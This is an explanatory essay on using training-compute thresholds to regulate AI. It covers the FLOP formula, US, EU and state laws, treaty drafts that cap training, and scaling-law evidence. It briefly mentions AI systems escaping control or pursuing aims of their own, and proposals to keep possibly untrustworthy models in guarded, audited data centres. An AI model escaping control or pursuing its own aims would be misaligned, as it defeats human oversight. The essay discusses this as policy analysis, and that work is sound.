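# Training compute as a proxy for AI risk: the case for it and the case against

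## What is training compute, and how did it become a stand-in for danger?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023 lawmakers have used it to identify models that might be dangerous, largely because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. The US federal government first did this in an executive order, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since put compute thresholds into statutes. Several draft treaties would go further and ban training above a set threshold. In all of these cases training compute is a proxy for danger, which people cannot measure directly.

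### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. This count is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the count to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's rating the car's speed.

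A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, the model first makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That costs 2 FLOP per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4 FLOP. The sum gives the standard estimate:

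C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It had nearly six times as many parameters as Chinchilla and was trained on about eleven times as many tokens, so its training took about 64 times the compute.

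The formula is approximate because it leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the passages the model reads at once. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N has to count only that fraction. Outsiders can't use the formula when the developer publishes neither N nor D, but someone who knows the hardware can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the speed each one sustains and by the seconds they ran. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would need about 69 days for the Llama run and about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

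### Which stages count

Pretraining is the first stage and usually uses the most compute. In it, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the software rewards its better attempts. During post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, reason at length and act. Inference means using the finished model to answer a request.

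Sources differ on what they count as "training compute". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard and that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out the test runs before it and everything after it. The legal counts are broader. California's includes the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the archived copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU's also includes synthetic data generation, which means running a model to write training material, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For a distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's outputs, the EU count includes the stronger model's compute as well, according to Technology's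 Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

These differences can determine whether a law covers a model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. A researcher following the usual convention would count only pretraining and list the model at 8 × 10^25, below California's threshold of 10^26. The law counts both, which puts the model above the threshold at 1.1 × 10^26. The definition mattered little when post-training used a negligible amount of compute, but it matters more as developers use more compute for that stage. The simple formula also works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model may generate many attempts, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, for each one that changes its parameters.

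None of these counts includes inference for users. A 1,000-token answer from the 405-billion-parameter model takes around 8 × 10^14 FLOP. About 47 billion such answers use as much compute as the model's training run, and a popular service can exceed that number. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's rules, the 2023 US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference. The state definitions also leave inference out.

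### From operations to harm

The argument for using training compute as a proxy for risk links compute to harm in four steps. More FLOP lower the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. A lower loss goes with greater general ability, as measured by tests of knowledge, reasoning or programming. Greater general ability brings particular hazards, such as skill at breaking into computers or at helping someone make a pathogen. In the wrong circumstances, these hazards lead to harm.

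California's statute, in AGORA's copy, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. But the statute selects the models it covers by the number of operations used to train them. Linking that number to catastrophic risk takes a chain of four inferences, and any one of them can fail even if the other three hold.

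The link from FLOP to loss is the strongest. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as relatively smooth and consistent, and researchers have fitted equations, known as scaling laws, to it. But a developer can waste compute on poor data, or on a model too large for the text available, and end up with a higher loss than a rival who used the same amount. Better training methods also let developers reach a lower loss with the same number of FLOP.

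Loss and ability diverge more easily, because loss is an average over all the test text, and a dangerous or useful skill may matter in only a small part of it. The same article reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple sums until training reached roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved abruptly. Critics reply that all-or-nothing scoring makes steady progress look sudden. They may be right, but that is little comfort to a regulator if what matters is whether the model gets the whole answer right. Post-training further weakens the link between compute and ability, because it can add a good deal of ability with comparatively few FLOP.

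A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to whether it poses a specific hazard. A strong model might be weak in biology because its developer removed the subject from its training data. Conversely, a model trained only on genetic sequences could help someone design a pathogen even though it can't hold a conversation. The 2023 US order evidently addressed this second case by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general figure. The US was the first government to use a compute threshold, and it did not apply a single number to all models, which would have assumed that danger per FLOP is about the same for each.

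The last link hardly depends on the model's training. Whether a hazardous skill hurts anybody depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it, what else an attacker would need, how well the targets defend themselves, and what people could already do without the model. California's definition excludes any risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

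Each link in the chain from training compute to harm weakens the correlation between the two, even when every link is strong. The simplest statistical model assumes that each quantity depends linearly on the one before it and on nothing else in the chain, so the correlations multiply. If each of the four links had a correlation of 0.9, a generous figure invented for illustration, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.66, and compute would account for a little under half of the variation in harm. The real links are not linear, and nobody has measured all four, so this calculation only illustrates how correlation weakens along a chain.

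*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* bases its case for the proxy only partly on the link between compute and ability. Nobody can train a model without compute, and the amount used is an objective number that a developer can estimate in advance and an inspector can check afterwards. Because a frontier training run costs many millions of dollars, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies without a written exemption. Few other measurements of a model have all of these properties. A test of hacking skill, for instance, is much more closely tied to the harm but needs a finished model. The drawback, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, is that thresholds center on what people can measure, even when they can't measure the underlying risk.

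### The figures in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 critique from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but by then state politicians had taken up the number. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it and, in the same month, asked for the advice that became the report by Bommasani and colleagues. SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10^26, became law in September 2025.

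Other states then copied California. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also had a cost test, but the legislature dropped it. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes how closely the amended version follows SB 53. The governor signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with a law that Wilson Sonsini, another firm, calls largely modelled on the other two. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the main addition. All three statutes count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot get below the compute threshold by switching number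 formats.

The European Union set a lower threshold. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission had to wait until 2 August 2026 for the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

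| Instrument | Compute figure | What follows from crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | No longer in force since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to assess and reduce it | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 (Stan) |
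| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 (Cooley) |
| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | 10^26 | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Most provisions start on 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits a year later (Wilson Sonsini) |

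"Large" in the three state laws means more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the heavier duties depend on revenue as well as FLOP. The EU also has a lower threshold that is easy to confuse with the American one for biology. In the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models*, 10^23 FLOP is the threshold above which a model that generates language or images counts as general-purpose.

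Under the European rule, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP bears the burden of showing that it falls short of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact warrant it. In the American states, the threshold defines a frontier model. California therefore counts a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP as a frontier model and excludes one trained with 9 × 10^25, regardless of what either can do. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

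Maldonado argues that the definitions have no strong technical basis, and she seems right about the choice of 10^26 in particular. The threshold was above every model then on sale, and nothing in the statutes' definitions ties it to a particular hazard. She names Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to pass it, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU has the same problem with its lower threshold of 10^25. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that experts and member governments had urged the Commission to update that threshold and that it had not committed to doing so. In California, a state department must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether the definition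 needs to change.

Every figure in the table is, in a broad sense, a reporting trigger, meaning that a developer who exceeds it must report, test or take precautions but may go on training. A training cap is a figure above which training is forbidden. Two rules that Bommasani and colleagues cite from other fields illustrate the difference. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve but remain free to grow. Children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach. A training cap resembles the lead rule, except that lead is itself poisonous, whereas FLOP are many causal steps removed from any injury.

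The case for using a compute threshold to trigger scrutiny does not also support a cap on training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, among the fuller defences of compute thresholds, recommends them as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with some means of updating the number. If a harmless model exceeds such a threshold, further scrutiny will presumably show that it is harmless, whereas a cap stops the training run before there is a model to examine.

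Current law comes closest to a cap in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar clause. Under both, a company that makes the required filing and pays towards the cost of oversight may train a model of any size.

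## Why do treaty drafts forbid training above a compute figure?

AI treaty drafts are meant to prevent some models from ever existing, so they need a rule that applies before there is a model to examine. Most of the reasons for basing that rule on training compute first appeared in defences of a milder policy, the reporting trigger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists six of these reasons.

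### Heim and Koessler's six criteria

According to Heim and Koessler, the most important of the six criteria, and perhaps the most controversial, is that training compute tracks risk, through the chain from loss to capability to harm. Capability can lead to harm through misuse or through models that pursue aims of their own, and Heim and Koessler add another route. People use a capable model more widely and trust it with more important work, so a fault such as biased output affects more of them. A capable model may also make fewer mistakes and resist manipulation better, and they admit that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Hooker (2024), whom they cite as a critic, questions whether compute is a proxy for risk at all.

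Compute is also easy to quantify. It is a single number, and a FLOP will mean the same thing in ten years, whereas a benchmark may go out of date quickly. There is no standard way of counting compute, but Heim and Koessler think this hardly matters when the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, because a 20 per cent discrepancy then amounts to about seven weeks of growth. This argument is reasonable for a reporting trigger but less convincing for a cap, where 20 per cent could separate a lawful run from a treaty violation. Heim and Koessler also recommend counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. In the cases they knew of, it never took more than about 14 per cent, except for one small robotics model. Fine-tuning's share has since grown.

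A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it chooses the number of parameters and the amount of data when it designs the model. A company about to commit tens of thousands of chips also has its own reasons to estimate accurately. A government can therefore impose duties that apply during the training run. For example, it might require strong protection against theft during the run, whereas a duty that depended on a test of the finished model would take effect too late.

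Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company that rents out chips can work out how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a proposal in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. Belfield adds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods with both civil and military uses that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory board, likewise argues that agreements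 can be checked through hardware because frontier AI needs a great deal of compute and inspectors can detect that compute.

A limit on training compute is hard to evade because, with the same architecture and training method, less compute produces a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could probably lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable. Better methods do allow the same ability with fewer FLOP, but Heim and Koessler class that as natural progress rather than evasion. Their distinction makes sense for a regulator who wants to know whether companies are acting in good faith. It is of little use to a treaty that aims to keep dangerous models from existing, because the developer's intent doesn't change how dangerous a model is.

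Compute thresholds meet the last criterion, narrow reach, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written just after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, argues that if regulators dropped compute and tested models directly for dangerous abilities, they would have to test every new model, which many startups could not afford. Other ways of choosing which models to test, such as the number of users, can't be applied until the model is on the market.

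How few developers a cap affects depends on the threshold and the price of chips. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, a $70 million run would cost a little over $13 million five years later. At their 2024 prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000, which many startups could raise. One of the treaty drafts sets its cap there, so it would not leave small developers alone as the state laws do.

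### A filter, or a ban

Heim and Koessler do not think the six criteria justify a ban. They want compute to serve only as an "initial filter", as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also proposes. In general, they think a crude proxy should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that heavier, more final ones should require better measures of risk. If a model exceeded the threshold, the developer's further duties would depend on tests and a risk assessment. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

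The precedent is how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and carries out a full study only if it does. Transformer's proposal also has a threshold check followed by tests, and the restrictions depend on the test results.

Heim and Koessler allow one exception. Compute alone may determine whether an obligation applies if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies. Their example is requiring the largest cloud providers to check who their customers are. This fits another of their rules, that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds.

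Belfield's proposal falls somewhere between the filter and the ban. He would first require notice of large training runs, then a risk assessment before each one, and eventually perhaps advance approval from regulators, as is required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The developer could argue that its model was safe, and the regulator would approve or refuse each run. A training cap forbids every run above the figure without such a case-by-case decision, unless the treaty provides for exceptions.

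### What the drafts would forbid

The idea of capping compute by treaty is about as old as the first legal compute threshold, which President Biden's executive order set in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, appeared a month later. Its main provision was a ban on developing AI systems above a compute limit, and it borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

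The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more detailed text two years later. Researchers at MIRI, a group in Berkeley, believe that AI developers are not on track to keep superintelligent systems under control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back AI development, possibly for decades. The draft sorts training runs by size.

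| Training run | Treatment in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The cap is a tenth of the EU's reporting trigger and a hundredth of California's. Chinchilla, at 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval, and the largest Llama 3.1 model used 38 times the permitted amount. Post-training has a separate limit because many existing models exceed the cap and anyone can download some of them. The drafters reason that governments cannot stop people from using those models but can stop large modifications. The lowest threshold is meant to leave hobbyists alone. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard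 AI chip, and the 16 chips cost around half a million dollars in 2025.

The draft defines the count with some care because a breach would have serious consequences. A training run is any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for better training settings. Developers would count operations either as run or as the equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever total was higher. The definition does not mention using one model to write training data for another, which the EU counts.

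For a training run between the two thresholds, a government would have to hand over the training code, give the coalition's technical body supervised access to all the data, and wait for written approval from on-site inspectors. Either the American or the Chinese side could withhold approval. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

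The technical body could authorise training runs above the cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The director could also change the thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries agreed to it.

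Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft has to rely on compute limits. Under the draft, governments are to assume that any unauthorised development beyond those limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The EU's presumption of systemic risk is much weaker because the provider can rebut it.

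The drafters call their figures guesses. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they chose a low cap because they think the harm from setting it too high would be enormous. This conflicts with Heim and Koessler's rule. The MIRI draft attaches the strictest possible requirement, a ban, to a threshold that Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, would have called very cautious even for a reporting duty. Heim and Koessler worry about burdening developers of harmless models and think a regulator can correct its mistakes, whereas Scher and colleagues think that setting the threshold too high even once could be catastrophic and leave no chance to correct it. If Scher and colleagues are right, a rule designed for correctable errors does not apply.

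Besides capping training compute, the draft requires states to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into facilities that inspectors can visit, and it restricts research into better training methods. The drafters expect that without the research restrictions, models would keep getting more capable below the cap. People could still use existing models, so the proposal is less drastic than a ban on AI, but it would stop nearly all progress in general-purpose systems.

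In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues call their version a "Compute Pause Button". It would halt training runs above a critical compute threshold. They don't commit to a number, but they mention that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP. Most of the paper is about enforcement, including chips with built-in FLOP limits, a worldwide chip register, licences and production quotas. They also considered other measures, such as how fast a system moves data between memory and processors or between chips. These help show what a cluster can actually do, but they found them too complicated and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

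Since better methods reduce the compute that a given ability needs, Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the threshold regularly. They cite the legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo and co-authors for a precedent in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission amend its compute threshold without returning to the full Parliament. The panel would monitor a broad set of ability tests and lower the threshold if a model reached some level of performance with less compute than any earlier model had needed. The panel would use these tests to set the cap, but not to decide whether a particular training run may go ahead.

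Scher and colleagues place both proposals in the same family as Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues for blocking the development of superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a newer scenario better known as Plan A, sets a different kind of limit. It describes what a group of forecasters thinks the American and Chinese governments should do, and in it the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could audit. Companies would go on training models there under "a moving capabilities ceiling", which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the most gifted humans, then spend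 about ten years using models at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

Plan A therefore limits ability and enforces the limit by controlling chips. It also controls methods. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a joint body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A ceiling on ability requires somebody to measure ability, and the other drafts are based on the view that nobody can be trusted to do that in time. Plan A can perhaps rely on such measurements because it keeps its models in guarded data centres and assumes that they may be untrustworthy. If a model turned out stronger than anyone expected, it would at least be inside a guarded data centre, though the plan would still depend on that security holding against it.

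### Why the drafters don't rely on tests

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training according to what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as "an available proxy". Belfield makes the same point about domestic regulation. Governments often learn what a system can do only after training or even after release, when it may already have done serious harm or been stolen.

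Waiting for the test results matters because a finished model is far harder to contain than a training run. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) explains why. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models fit into about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive. Training also leaves copies behind, because developers spread the model over many chips and save versions as they go. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival. Once such a model exists, a treaty would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models, and cover much smaller clusters.

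Tests can also miss abilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where engineers know how aircraft fail and can calculate the risk from long records. AI has no such record, and a test for a known danger will not reveal one that nobody has thought of. Barnett adds that benchmarks often fail to capture the abilities that matter, so a score is hard to translate into a level of risk. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but it does not show that compute reveals unknown dangers any better. A compute cap guards against those dangers only if the models below it are too weak to have them, and somebody has to judge how weak that is, presumably with the help of tests.

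The drafters' remaining reason is diplomatic. Scher and colleagues note that arms-control agreements often contain numerical caps, which prevent disputes over vaguer wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships, and the signatories had to scrap dozens of large ships to comply. Two governments that distrust each other could argue for years about whether a model is "dangerous", but they would have less room to dispute whether a training run had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could also check the compute used without studying the other side's most advanced model.

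The analogy is weaker on what the number measures. Limiting kilotons directly limits a device's explosive power, but limiting FLOPs only limits the computation used to train a model, and the same amount of computation can produce a stronger model next year. Under the MIRI draft, officials would also still have to agree on what counts as worrying behaviour in a monitored run and which large projects are safe enough for an exception. The cap does set a default, though, because a run above it does not happen unless the two sides agree.

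None of these proposals would abandon testing. The MIRI draft lets officials examine a model partway through training, which partly answers the objection that tests come too late, but only for runs below the cap. Barnett wants governments to track abilities now so that they know when to impose restraints. Tests have a supporting role in both cases because the drafters do not want the decision to train a much larger model to depend on test results.

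### Two conditions for a cap

Barnett examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development. He uses the MIRI draft as his model of restraint, so he describes what a cap needs as someone who favours one. For a cap to work, he says, advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips to train, and models that developers can train below the cap must remain non-dangerous.

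The second condition is more demanding than it sounds, because Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" broadly. The term covers a model that could cause a catastrophe, one that could substantially help to develop such a model, and any model that somebody could modify to do either. A system that is harmless at release might therefore still break the condition, if a later user could turn it into a capable AI researcher with some further training.

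The condition also has to hold for as long as the treaty does. Barnett proposes lowering the cap as more efficient training reduces the compute needed for a dangerous model. He thinks this would probably stop working at some point, for instance if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model. Even before then, a lower cap would apply only to new training runs, not to models that people had already trained and shared under the old cap.

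## How closely does training compute track what a model can do?

Barnett's second condition, that models below the cap stay harmless, depends on how well training FLOP determine a model's ability. Researchers can predict pretraining loss from compute quite closely, as long as the developer keeps to one way of training. Loss predicts general ability less closely, and OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in November and December 2026 that give some idea of how much less.

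### From compute to loss

To measure a model's loss, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, they then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

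The usual scaling law for loss has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by fitting the equation to a series of training runs, most of them small. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model could not predict for certain whether a letter will end with "regards" or "best wishes". The term A/N^a is the extra loss from too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little training text. The exponents a and b determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow.

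Suppose, for illustration, that both exponents are 0.3. Ten times as many parameters then halve the second term, and ten times as many tokens halve the third. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, halving both terms takes a hundred times the compute. More generally, if a developer splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the loss above E is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With these exponents, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29 per cent of the remaining loss above E.

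*Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, describes the resulting curve as close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude. Frontier developers trust it enough to fit it on small models and then commit a year of cluster time on the strength of the extrapolation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

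The FLOP count alone does not determine the loss, because N and D enter the equation separately. With the same exponents, a developer could build a model ten times larger than the optimal size and train it on a tenth of the text without changing the FLOP count. The model-size term would halve and the data term would double, making the reducible loss 25 per cent higher. A better split could have reached that loss with less than a quarter of the compute. The constants also apply to one combination of data, architecture and training method, and changing any of these gives a different curve.

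The equation also gives no information about any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on knowing some branch of chemistry, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1. The model has gone from near ignorance to fair competence in that branch, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0004.

### Putting ability on one scale

Measuring ability is harder than measuring loss, because any one benchmark covers only a narrow range. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that every model has one ability and every benchmark one difficulty, related by

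score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models, leaving out any model that had results on three or fewer benchmarks. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same method, with newer data and different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

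The fit included no information about compute or release dates, so nothing in the method forces ability to rise with compute. To see whether it does, Ho and colleagues compared models within a family, meaning models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same data and methods. For each family they fitted

ability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from a given proportional increase in compute, and b reflects the quality of the data and methods. Three families had enough data, all of them from Meta. In each, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The last two columns of the table follow from k by arithmetic.

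| Models | k | Gain from 10 times the compute | Compute multiple that would close the GPT-4o to o3 gap (0.74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 61 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | about 480 |
| All models with a compute estimate | 0.22 | 0.51 | 29 |

This is good evidence that more compute makes a model more capable when everything else is held constant, but weaker evidence about how much more capable. The slope for Llama 2 is about two-thirds steeper than for Llama 3.1, and because compute enters through a logarithm, this produces a twelvefold disagreement in the last column. Ho and colleagues can't explain why the Llama 3.1 slope is so flat. They are suspicious of that estimate but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. Each family also has only four models, which is few for fitting a line.

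The estimate in the last row looks more reliable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.24, but Ho and colleagues warn that it is biased upwards. The largest training runs tend to be the most recent, so they also used better methods, and the estimate for compute includes some of the gain from those methods. While compute and methods improve together, a regulator may not care which is responsible. A cap on compute would separate the two, because methods would keep improving while compute stayed fixed.

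Two models with the same overall ability score can also be good at rather different things. The overall score predicted results fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, explaining about 81 per cent of the variation on average. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall ability implied on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

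### Small models that beat large ones

Training compute tracks capability less closely across models from many developers than within a single family. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), the best-known critic of the compute proxy, calls the link between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, took her main evidence from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. In about two years, the best average score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59 to 77.15 per cent. Over the same period, developers submitted a growing number of large models that scored below the best small one.

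In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. In another, Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM with about 4.5 per cent as many parameters.

These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws measure training compute in FLOP, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. By the developers' own figures, Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes around 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, which takes 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon still performed worse than a model trained with much less compute, but it used only about five times as much compute, despite having more than twenty times as many parameters. BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, with roughly half the compute of Llama 3 8B, so the fact that a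 good small model outperformed it is not clearly a failure of the compute proxy.

In Hooker's examples, the models that perform better are also newer. Much of what she found therefore reflects progress over time, and her examples provide little evidence about how well compute ranks models from the same year. They are still a strong argument against writing a fixed compute threshold into a statute or treaty, because it would apply to next year's models as well as this year's.

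She gives three reasons why performance doesn't always track compute. Developers can remove duplicates and poor material from the training data, so the model needs less data. They can add techniques such as instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and uses few FLOP compared with pretraining. A new architecture can also change the relationship between compute and performance, as happened in image recognition after 2012, when convolutional neural networks became the dominant method. Any forecast based on earlier methods would have been useless after that change.

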